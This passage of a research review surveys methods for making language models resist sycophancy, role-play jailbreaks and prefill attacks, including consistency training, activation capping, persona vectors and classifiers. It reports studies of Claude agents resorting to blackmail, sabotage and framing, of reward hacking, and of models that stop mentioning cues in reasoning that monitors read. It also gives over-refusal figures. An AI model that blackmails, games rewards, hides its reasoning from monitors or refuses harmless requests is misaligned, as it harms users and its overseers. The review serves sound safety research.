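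Safety training may also work only in situations that resemble its examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined this using fictional dilemmas in which Claude, acting as an agent, could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%.

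Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then got the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, using conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations were less like the test, yet the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate rose back to 19%.

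Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where its safety training has gaps. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but the tests gave the model tools and a job. It may have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often goes. In support of this, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

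The result most relevant to personas is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in one of the scenarios was not called Claude. A different name is about the smallest persona anyone can assign, so some of the safety training seems to apply to the character of Claude and not to the model as a whole. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude from their work on activations that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant but ties it there only loosely. The name can't be the whole explanation, however, because Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

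These tests measured how an agent behaves in tempting situations, and a manipulative user may affect it differently. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. Such training would help against a widely copied prompt, but less against a user who rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

Lindsey (2026) writes more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement carries less weight than an experiment, but his team at Anthropic can study Claude's training more closely than outsiders can.

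There is also evidence that training against a specific failure can carry over to new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would each reduce one of ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The strongest methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, although a capability test would not necessarily detect a new reluctance to write fiction.

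Poor generalisation is therefore not inevitable, but a method that reduces sycophancy on a second sycophancy test has only generalised to a similar problem. Generalising from one kind of failure to another is harder, and the available evidence is discouraging. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, making models less sycophantic did not consistently change how often they refused harmful requests. A developer who wants a model to withstand both flattery and role-play will probably have to train against each.

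## Training models to ignore pressure and role-play framing

A model that gives way to praise or role-play often replies well when the user leaves the extra text out. *Consistency training* uses those good replies as training material. The developer records how the model handles a clean prompt and then trains it to behave the same way when the prompt comes wrapped in praise, an opinion or a role. *Position* (2026), which argues for self-consistency as a general training goal, treats sycophancy as a failure of the condition

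f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is the clean prompt, g adds the wrapping, and f is the model's behaviour. A jailbreak violates the same condition, so one method might in principle deal with both. For the online shop, a training pair could look like this.

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | A customer asks for the staff discount code |
| Model's own reply | The assistant politely declines and mentions the public offers |
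| Wrapped prompt | The customer tells the assistant to play a generous shopkeeper who gives codes to everyone, then asks the shopkeeper for the code |
| Training target | The same polite reply |

In another pair, a paragraph of praise could come before the same request. The developer has to decide which additions the model should ignore, but doesn't need to write an ideal reply.

### Matching the words or the activations

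Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared two ways of training on such pairs. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the words of the reply. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it to give that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt. For one pair, the loss that training reduces is

L_BCT(θ) = −log π_θ(y | x_wrapped)

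where π_θ is the model with weights θ. The less likely the wrapping makes the clean answer, the larger the loss.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) works on how the model reads the prompt and ignores the reply. Its loss is the squared distance between two sets of activations, averaged over layers ℓ and tokens t:

L_ACT(θ) = mean over ℓ, t of ‖h_θ,ℓ,t(x_wrapped) − h_θ₀,ℓ,t(x_clean)‖²

Here h is the vector of activations and θ₀ stands for the weights before training, so the clean activations are a fixed target. Activation capping limits a model's activations while it runs, whereas ACT changes the weights.

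Many tokens in the wrapped prompt have no counterpart in the clean one, so ACT compares only the ending that the two prompts share. If the customer praises the assistant and then asks for the code, the shared ending is the request, and the model learns to process it as though the praise had not come first. If the praise follows the request, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves ACT much less to compare.

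The idea for ACT came from the earlier patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where swapping activations at every layer raised the rate of avoiding sycophantic answers from 49% to 86%. Swapping them at a single middle layer raised it only to 65%, so the user's suggestion must also have acted through other layers. ACT training raised the rate to 64%, about two-fifths of the gain from patching every layer. ACT's gain may have been smaller because it covered only the end of the prompt, while patching covered all of it.

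### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play, misleading additions or long lists of innocent requests. They paired each clean prompt with its wrapped version and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the first but answered the second, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. The last two rows cover harmless requests chosen because they look harmful.

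| Measure | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy on the same test without suggestions | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Attack success rate, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Attack success rate, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Answered harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

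BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in ClearHarm, but the model refused 27% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 2% before. These over-refusal figures are rough because the two sets contain only 86 and 105 requests. Ordinary users also seldom write anything that looks so suspicious. Other BCT settings led to fewer refusals but were somewhat less safe. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would also help, but did not test this.

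Gemini showed little sycophancy on this test before training. Both methods raised the avoidance rate by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points in four open Gemma models, which started out more sycophantic. Using the model's own replies as training targets also mattered. Training Gemini on old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead reduced its accuracy without suggestions from 90% to 66%.

The two methods also produced different kinds of refusal. In one published example, the user told Gemini to play a boastful know-all and asked for help with making an illegal drug. The BCT-trained model dropped the role and gave a standard refusal, while the ACT-trained model kept boasting but left out the instructions. The second reply is closer to how the shopkeeper should behave, staying in character without revealing the code. BCT can't easily teach this because its training target is the Assistant's plain refusal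 of the clean prompt. However, about half of the ClearHarm jailbreaks still worked on the ACT-trained model.

### Does resistance transfer?

If sycophancy and jailbreaks are one problem, training against either should help with the other. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B. It also introduced two methods related to ACT: AttCT, which matches how each attention head divides its attention among the tokens of the prompt, and MLPCT, which matches activations in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time.

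BCT on jailbreaks alone made the model less sycophantic, reducing the extra influence of a user's suggestion to 42% of its original strength. The researchers count this as positive transfer, but the training did not make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which succeeded 49% of the time before and 51% after. The drop in sycophancy therefore did not come from jailbreak resistance carrying over. In the other direction, MLPCT on sycophancy removed 96% of the suggestion's extra influence and left the jailbreak success rate at 47%, in line with *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*.

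A third model had learned through BCT to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers. The paper's main text reports that jailbreaks then succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%, and presents this as harmful transfer. An appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would mean the model became much more resistant to jailbreaks. Only one can be right, so the result can't yet show whether this training helps or harms resistance to jailbreaks.

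BCT's failure against jailbreaks is surprising because Irpan and colleagues had used it on Gemma 3 27B to cut the ClearHarm success rate from 76% to 11%. Across the five models that Gautam and colleagues tested, the average went from 35% to 36%. The later study used far less training material, between 65 and 175 usable requests per model, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may be enough to explain the gap. AttCT did better, lowering the average to 27%, but it raised the rate from 6% to 27% in the model that had been the most cautious.

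### Forty-four characters

Gautam and colleagues also examined a gradual kind of role-play in which the prompt lists innocent facts about a person, such as a birthplace or favourite foods, and the model begins to answer as that person without being assigned a character. They tested a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with 24 harmful and 20 harmless figures from history and fiction. They trained the model on 200 pairs that used facts about Hitler, then tested it on all 44 characters. A judge model scored its answers to two moral questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers. The table shows the results with 32 facts in the prompt.

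| Training | Harmful figures: took on the identity | Harmful figures: safety score | Harmless figures: took on the identity | Harmless figures: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |

BCT worked just as well when the training facts described Gandhi, so the model had evidently learned to resist biographical prompts in general. But the perfect scores are less impressive because the test paired new characters with questions from training, and the model may simply have learned good answers to those questions. MLPCT also scored exactly 60 for each of the 20 harmless figures, which suggests that the model was giving a stock reply.

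### Where matching activations fails

ACT and similar methods need a clean counterpart to the text that causes the problem, which doesn't always exist. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. Those words come after the prompt, so the model's activations on the prompt are the same with and without the attack, and ACT has nothing to correct. BCT reduced the extra compliance caused by these openings from 52% to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to zero in Gemma 3 27B. ACT left Llama almost unchanged and made Gemma worse.

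Persistent users cause a similar problem. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject every answer for 20 turns. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so most of the conversation has no counterpart in it. By the last turn, Gemma 3 27B sounded highly distressed in 62% of conversations about everyday requests. The rate was zero after BCT and between 85% and 90% after the three activation methods. Social pressure can come in a single prompt or build over a conversation. In a summary for a wider audience, they recommend activation methods when the wrapping surrounds a single prompt and BCT when the failure develops over the whole reply or conversation.

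The BCT model trained to respond calmly to pushback had a higher average safety score than the original model when facts about five notorious people came before the question (63 compared with 53), but a lower one when the same facts came after it (48 compared with 78). The researchers suggest that this training had also made the model more cooperative about role-play.

### Practising on the model's own replies

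BCT shows the model finished answers that it wrote to a different prompt. It gets no practice at recovering from the mistakes it makes when the wrapping is present. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the wrapped prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the clean prompt and scores each token of the reply:

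δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x_wrapped) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, x_clean)

Here π_T is the frozen copy and y_<t is the reply so far. Suppose that, given the role-play prompt, the model assigns a certain opening word a probability of 0.6, and the copy assigns it 0.06. Then δ is about 2.3, and training makes the word less likely. Averaging δ over the model's own replies gives the KL divergence between the model's behaviour on the wrapped prompt and the copy's behaviour on the clean one.

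Across three open models, this method, called OPCT, reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks the two methods did about equally well. Han and colleagues then trained an attacking model separately against each defended one, which is a much harder test. The attacks succeeded 97% of the time on average without a defence. Against two Qwen models they succeeded 12% and 4% of the time after BCT, and 0% and 1% after OPCT. (The paper's abstract gives BCT a worse average than its detailed results support.)

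This comparison may understate how well BCT can work. BCT reduced one model, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while OPCT preserved much more of its ability. Irpan and colleagues saw no such drop in Gemini, so a better-tuned BCT might have closed some of the gap. OPCT needs more computing because the model must write new replies throughout training.

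One possible weakness is that the copy scores each word based on the words before it. If the copy's safety training is shallow, it will penalize the opening words of a harmful reply but few of the words that follow. Measuring where in the reply δ is largest would show how far this limits the method.

### Copying a bad answer

All these methods treat the model's clean behaviour as correct. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when that behaviour is wrong by applying seven kinds of consistency training to 108 open models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They made some models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. These models learned to confirm whatever the user proposed, including wrong answers.

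Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only a quarter of 174 runs. On average, ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, although BCT's results varied so much that the increase could be due to chance. The same two methods cut *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a task's grading, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable behavior, so consistency training strengthens it, while reward hacking takes many forms, so the training tends to remove it.

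They attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to their own models already being sycophantic, so that even the replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This needs a little more explanation, since the published example of a clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with. Perhaps a model trained on replies that agree with users starts to validate and praise them whatever they write.

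The danger seems to depend on the order of training. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions that had already been through post-training, so Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means first. Refusal held up less well. On a separate test, the average harmful-compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The score is still low, and ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but a developer would want to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

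Filtering can remove some bad training targets. Irpan and colleagues discarded pairs in which the model had not refused the clean request, and a judge model can usually recognise a refusal. Factual errors are harder to filter out because the developer has to know the right answer, and could then train on it directly. The training data in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) included 239 questions on which the user's hint was correct. On 144 of them, Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the hint, so BCT was training the model to prefer its own wrong answer.

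### Models that stop mentioning the cue

BCT trains a model to copy its reply to the clean prompt, which never refers to the wrapping. The model therefore learns not to mention the user's praise or opinion, whether or not it still responds to them. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reply, including its reasoning, referred to an added cue when that cue had switched the model's answer to the one suggested. After BCT, two open models mentioned the cue much less often, even with kinds of cue that were not in the training data.

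In the persuasion experiments, a model sometimes remarked that the user was flattering it. After BCT, flattery might still work but the model might no longer mention it, so a developer who monitors the model's reasoning would lose a useful warning sign.

Some of the decline could be a statistical effect. The researchers compared one reply with the cue and one without, and two replies to the same question can differ by chance. If BCT eliminated most of the switches that the cue caused, chance switches would make up more of the remainder, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that did not affect it. This effect probably doesn't explain all of the decline, because the researchers' own method reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B followed unfamiliar cues by about the same amount, with no significant fall in how often it mentioned them.

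That method, *rate matching*, rewards the outcome and leaves the wording free. For each question, the model writes 128 replies with the cue and 128 without. Let p_w and p_c be the shares of replies that give the suggested answer with and without the cue. Each reply to the wrapped prompt then earns

r = −(p_w − p_c)(T − p_w)

where T is 1 if the reply gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. With p_w at 40% and p_c at 5%, a reply that follows the cue earns −0.21 and any other earns +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, all the rewards are zero. Mentioning the cue never affects the score directly.

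In the other model, GPT OSS 20B, rate matching also reduced the influence of unfamiliar cues, whereas BCT had no significant effect on average. However, rate matching made the model mention the training cue less often, so it does not fully solve the problem. It also requires many replies. Training on 64 questions took 16,384, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT.

Imran and colleagues tested only sycophancy, but the approach might suit role-play well. If T recorded whether a reply contained the staff code, the shop's assistant could receive a full reward for refusing in the shopkeeper's voice. BCT would instead train it towards the Assistant's usual wording.

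### When the framing should change the answer

Consistency training can teach a model to ignore correct hints as well as incorrect ones. Gupta and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching. They then gave the models hints on questions they had answered incorrectly without help. Before training, the models followed more than half of the hints, whether correct or incorrect. After training, they followed far fewer, and the influence of correct hints fell about as much as that of incorrect ones. Earlier evaluations used only incorrect hints, so they would have shown the improvement but missed the loss.

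The result is hardly surprising, because the hints came without evidence and a model that didn't know the answer had little basis for telling right hints from wrong ones. About 80% of the hints in training were also wrong, so ignoring them was sensible there, but it may be a poor policy with real users. If a user and a model make independent errors and disagree, the user is more likely to be correct whenever the user is right more often on that kind of question. Training mostly on wrong hints prepares a model for users who know less than it does. Gupta and colleagues changed BCT's targets to account for whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the model's resistance to hints without making it selective.

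The position of a hint also mattered. Every hint in the training data came before the question. When the researchers moved the hints to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of their harmful influence, and BCT made Llama follow them more often than the original model had. Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. A manipulator can easily move a compliment to the end of a message, though a developer could vary the position of hints during training.

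The researchers also found that the trained models still used the internal route by which hints reach the answer, although hints had become less effective. They took a few attention heads known to carry hints and reset them to the values they had without a hint. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the hint-induced errors that remained after training, about the same share as in the original models.

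For forbidden requests, the equivalent of a correct hint is context that makes the request acceptable. Praise and role-play don't entitle a customer to the staff code, so the model should give the same answer about the code whether or not the prompt includes them. The reply should change if the shop's system prompt allows the assistant to give staff the code, or if a user explains that a question about poison concerns a wasps' nest. A model trained only on pairs with identical answers would get no practice at making this distinction, so a developer would also need examples in which the added context should change the reply.

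Fiction is harder to classify. In one example from Han and colleagues, the clean prompt asks for a script that tricks people into giving away personal information, and the wrapped prompt asks for a film scene in which a caller does this to a victim. The BCT-trained model wrote the scene and the OPCT-trained model refused, which the researchers count as a success for OPCT. By pairing the two prompts, they assumed that the film framing made no difference. A scene with a script that a fraudster could read out over the phone would be harmful however it was framed, but films often show fraud without offering a usable script, and a screenwriter could fairly object to being refused.

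## Keeping the model in its default persona, and checks outside the model

Consistency training changes a model's weights so that pressure and role-play have less effect. Developers can also correct the model's activations as it writes, without changing the weights, to keep them close to those of the default Assistant persona. Other defences train or instruct the model to have a safer character. All of these depend on the model to refuse, so developers also add checks that work whatever character it is playing.

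### Activation capping

The Assistant Axis is the direction that separates the Assistant's usual activations from those of other characters. Steering a model along it makes harmful replies to persona prompts rarer, but constant steering risks making the model less capable, according to Anthropic. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which acts only when the model is too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, it changes the activations h as follows:

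h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position the cap allows.

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the position rises to 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so h stays the same. In both cases, the part of h at right angles to v doesn't change, so the layer keeps most of what it has computed about the subject.

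Lu and colleagues tried four values of τ and found the best compromise between safety and ability at the 25th percentile of the positions in a large collection of replies, close to the Assistant's average. A floor at that average must affect many ordinary replies, perhaps half of them, if only slightly, although Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour untouched.

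Capping was useful only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They cut harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected capping might weaken a model's softer skills. They used the same tests to choose the settings, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

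Many harmful replies remained. Without capping, 65.3% to 88.5% of replies were harmful. A 60% cut would leave 26% to 35% harmful. If the cut is roughly 50%, according to Anthropic's summary, 33% to 44% would still be harmful.

The models were open, non-reasoning models, and none was at the frontier. The prompts came from an existing collection, and nobody wrote new ones to defeat the capped models, so the results don't show how well capping would work against an attacker who adapts. None of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play. In one example, a capped Qwen still played an information broker involved in insider trading, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused when the user asked for help with something harmful. This is encouraging for people who use models for fiction, though it is only one conversation.

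Capping also cannot undo other changes that training makes to a model's character. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen 3 32B on different sets of invented documents about people who use AI assistants. The users mostly wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another. The model trained on the second set attributed bad intentions to users in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Capping left the differences in the models' beliefs and trust largely intact.

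### Whether capping reduces sycophancy

Keeping a model near its Assistant persona could do little to reduce sycophancy, or could even increase it, if that persona is too eager to please. When Lu and colleagues steered pretrained models towards the Assistant, the models more often described themselves in agreeable terms, such as friendly and kind. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) links agreeable personas to sycophancy, and Kelkar and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.87.

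The compliant direction that Zhong and Li found is nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, which is another reason to doubt that capping would correct an over-obliging Assistant.

Capping did help in the conversation where Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that it was conscious. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged appropriately and did not reinforce the delusion. But the sycophancy in the original conversation had appeared as the model drifted away from the Assistant persona, so the example does not show what capping would do to an Assistant that flatters users without drifting. The user's messages were also written in reply to the uncapped model, and a real user might have pressed the capped one harder.

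The closest thing to a direct test is in an appendix to the study by Kelkar and colleagues, who also steered their two models along the Assistant Axis itself. The table shows how strongly the models favoured the answer that matched the user's stated opinion, measured in log-odds, and how much steering changed this.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the user's answer before steering | 1.01 | 3.00 |
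| Change from steering along the Assistant Axis | −0.38 | −2.41 |
| Change from steering along a purpose-built sycophancy direction | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Average change from ten random directions | −0.15 | −0.76 |

In Qwen, steering along the axis reduced the preference more than steering along the direction built for that purpose. But the effects of the random directions varied widely, and the effect of the axis was only about 1.8 standard deviations beyond their average in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. More importantly, the paper does not state which way along the axis the researchers steered. The result suggests that capping might reduce sycophancy if they steered towards the Assistant, but might increase it if they steered away.

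*Social Priors* hints that keeping a model close to its default Assistant persona may not reduce sycophancy. The model that had learned to distrust users drifted furthest from the Assistant persona but was also the least sycophantic. Its distrust could explain both results, so this is weak evidence about how the Assistant axis itself relates to sycophancy.

No published study appears to have run a standard sycophancy test on a capped model. Researchers could do this fairly easily by comparing results with and without capping in short conversations, where the model has had little chance to drift. They could then repeat the test with forbidden requests accompanied by praise.

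### Persona vectors

A developer can also target sycophancy directly using *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each vector is a direction in the model's activations that represents a single trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To compute one, the developer describes the trait in words, and an automated process gets the model to write replies with and without it. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies.

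A developer can monitor the model's position along a sycophancy vector during a conversation, or compare it before and after further training to see whether new data has made the model more sycophantic. This might have provided an early warning about the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released without testing it for sycophancy.

The vectors can also help prevent the change. In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the sycophancy vector to the activations *during* training. Suppose the training examples would move the model three units towards sycophancy. If the developer supplies those three units, the model can match the examples without changing its weights in that direction. The developer then removes the added vector, and the model should be about as sycophantic as it was before. In practice, the added vector is unlikely to offset the change exactly, and the developer has to know in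 advance which traits to guard against.

The gauge could also check other kinds of training. A standard way to reduce sycophancy is to have a second model score each reply for sycophancy and subtract that score from the reward. *CS 224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford University, points out that this method uses only the text, not the activations. A persona vector could help show whether the model has also changed internally.

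A single vector may be too crude, though. Agreement and praise have separate directions, so a low reading on one would not rule out the other. Steering can also have side effects, such as the loss of justified agreement that Buchan found.

### Training on personality statements

Developers can try to train a more stable character into a model. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 66 short statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, taken from a public collection of personality-test items. The model learned to disagree with undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". None of the statements mentioned a harmful request.

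The method makes this harder by disturbing the model's activations during training. In simplified form, it solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(f(x) + δ, y)

where θ is the model's weights, x is the statement, f(x) is the activations it produces, y is the correct response (disagreement), and L is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give that response. The inner step finds the disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that pushes the model hardest towards agreeing. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees anyway. An assigned persona also changes a model's activations, so resisting these disturbances might help it resist a persona.

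After a few minutes of training on one GPU, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful replies to direct requests or to five automated jailbreak methods. Its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. In Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate fell by 82%. Training on harmless material had effects beyond that material, as it did in "Teaching Claude Why", where conversations about ethical dilemmas improved Claude's conduct in unrelated tests.

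Over-refusal also increased. Qwen refused 66% of a set of harmless requests chosen because they look dangerous, up from 53%. An older version of the method, trained on thousands of harmful requests, refused 99% of the same harmless requests at a similar level of safety.

The role of personality is less clear than the main result suggests. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on reversed answers, shuffled answers and traits unrelated to safety. These models eventually became hard to jailbreak too, but they lost much more of their general knowledge. Learning the right personality may therefore have done more to preserve that knowledge than to produce the resistance. In the main version, the correct response to every statement was the same sentence of disagreement, so the model may partly have learned to say no.

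This could reduce sycophancy if the model develops a habit of disagreeing, or increase it if the model's character becomes more agreeable. The main evaluation covered harmful requests, general ability and over-refusal, but not sycophancy. Jailbreak results were not reported separately for role-play or social pressure. All three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Protective personas and refusals in character

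An operator who cannot retrain the model can still use a persona as a defence. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), describing the model in its prompt as a "Safety Monitor" raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. A very short description of the same persona raised them by only 8.9 percentage points. This fits the theory of Wolf and colleagues, in which a longer protective prompt takes more text to overcome.

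The method appears to work only if the model retains its earlier safety training. Two models had apparently lost theirs when they were trained to imitate another model's reasoning, and they refused nothing, with or without the persona. Personas can also make a model less accurate. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, describing the model as an expert lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest description and to 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a small add-on that turns on persona behaviour only for requests where it helps.

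A reminder can also help partway through a conversation. Ding and colleagues found that after a long coding session, one added prompt largely restored the usual Assistant manner in all 23 of their models, but summarising the session to save space did not reliably do so. They measured manner, not refusal, so the reminder might not restore a safeguard as well.

These methods are awkward for products built on role-play, such as games and companion apps. If the model always refuses with the Assistant's standard apology, it drops the character whenever a user says something borderline. The alternative is an *in-character refusal*, in which the model declines in the character's voice, even if the character would be willing to break the rule. The generous shopkeeper could laugh, say that the staff codes stay behind the counter, and offer the public discount instead.

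An operator can get such refusals by writing the limits into the character, describing both how the shopkeeper talks and what he never gives away. A refusal is then a plausible next line for the shopkeeper, so the model can follow the rule without breaking character. Rate matching, which rewards the outcome rather than the wording, could also train models to refuse in character. Claude's constitution has a similar aim, comparing Claude to an actor whose values stay the same across roles.

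Sometimes the model should drop the character. A user in a crisis needs to know that an offer of help is serious, and making it in a pirate's voice could obscure that. In-character refusals are also harder to count, because a search for stock phrases such as "I can't" would miss a refusal phrased as a shopkeeper's joke.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

All the defences described so far leave the decision to a model that the user is trying to influence. A classifier outside the model instead estimates how likely a message or reply is to contain forbidden content, and if the estimate is too high, the system blocks the message or stops the reply.

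Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are among the best documented checks outside the model. The developer writes a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate many examples for training the classifiers. (This list is separate from Claude's constitution.) In January 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifiers had cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also reported that they increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

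In January 2026, Anthropic described a version in which a lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. This version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost about 40 times less to run than using the expensive classifier on every exchange.

A classifier that blocks only 0.05% of traffic can still block mostly harmless requests. Suppose ten of every million requests are for help with a weapon. The classifier blocks about 500 requests per million, so even if it catches all ten, 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. This is one reason to reserve such classifiers for subjects where a single failure could be catastrophic. They would not protect a shop's discount code, but the shop could use a simple filter that blocks any reply containing the code.

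A classifier is hard to manipulate through flattery or role-play because it is trained to label text correctly, not to write replies that people like, and it has no persona for the user to replace. If it reads only the model's reply, the user's praise or role-play can affect its decision only by changing that reply. A poison recipe, for example, contains the same ingredients whichever character the model is playing.

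Two layers together can let through far fewer attacks than either alone. If a persona prompt gets a harmful reply from a capped model 30% of the time, and a classifier misses 5% of harmful replies, only 1.5% of attempts succeed. This assumes that the classifier is equally likely to miss any harmful reply. If persona replies are unusually hard to classify, for example because they look like fiction, more attempts will succeed.

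Some content cannot be judged without its context. A list of a website's weaknesses can help its owner fix them or help an attacker break in, and a short answer may be harmless or harmful depending on the question. For this reason, Anthropic's newer system evaluates replies together with the conversation. But the conversation also includes the user's claims about who they are and why they are asking, which a classifier usually cannot verify any better than the model can. The lightweight check also uses the model's activations, which a persona can change, so it is not fully independent of the persona.

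### Verified users and monitored accounts

If the right answer depends on who is asking, the system needs evidence of identity from outside the conversation. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, OpenAI asks security professionals to verify their identity before using its models for sensitive work. The shop could similarly keep the staff code out of the assistant's prompt and show it only to employees who have logged in, so that the assistant cannot reveal the code however persuasive a customer is.

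Verification can change which policy does less harm. Suppose helping one liar does 99 times as much harm as helping one honest professional does good. By the earlier formula, the model should refuse everyone if more than 1% of claimants are lying, so it should refuse if 100 of every 1,000 are. Now suppose a check turns away 95 of those liars and none of the honest professionals. Only 5 of the remaining 905 claimants are lying, or about 0.6%, so helping becomes the better policy.

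Real checks also turn away honest people, such as independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them, and require users to hand over personal documents. A verified name also does not show that a user has permission. Many of the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs claimed to own the systems they were attacking, and proof of identity would not have shown whether they did. Proof that they controlled the website would have been more useful.

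Providers can monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations. A request to scan a network may be routine, but requests from the same account to scan thirty companies in a week are more suspicious. Account monitoring is one of the few defences suited to attackers who split an operation into tasks that each look innocent, as the group that posed as a security firm did.

Monitoring also limits repeated attempts. Suppose a persona prompt works 2% of the time, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. The chance that the user succeeds before losing the account is

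0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 17%

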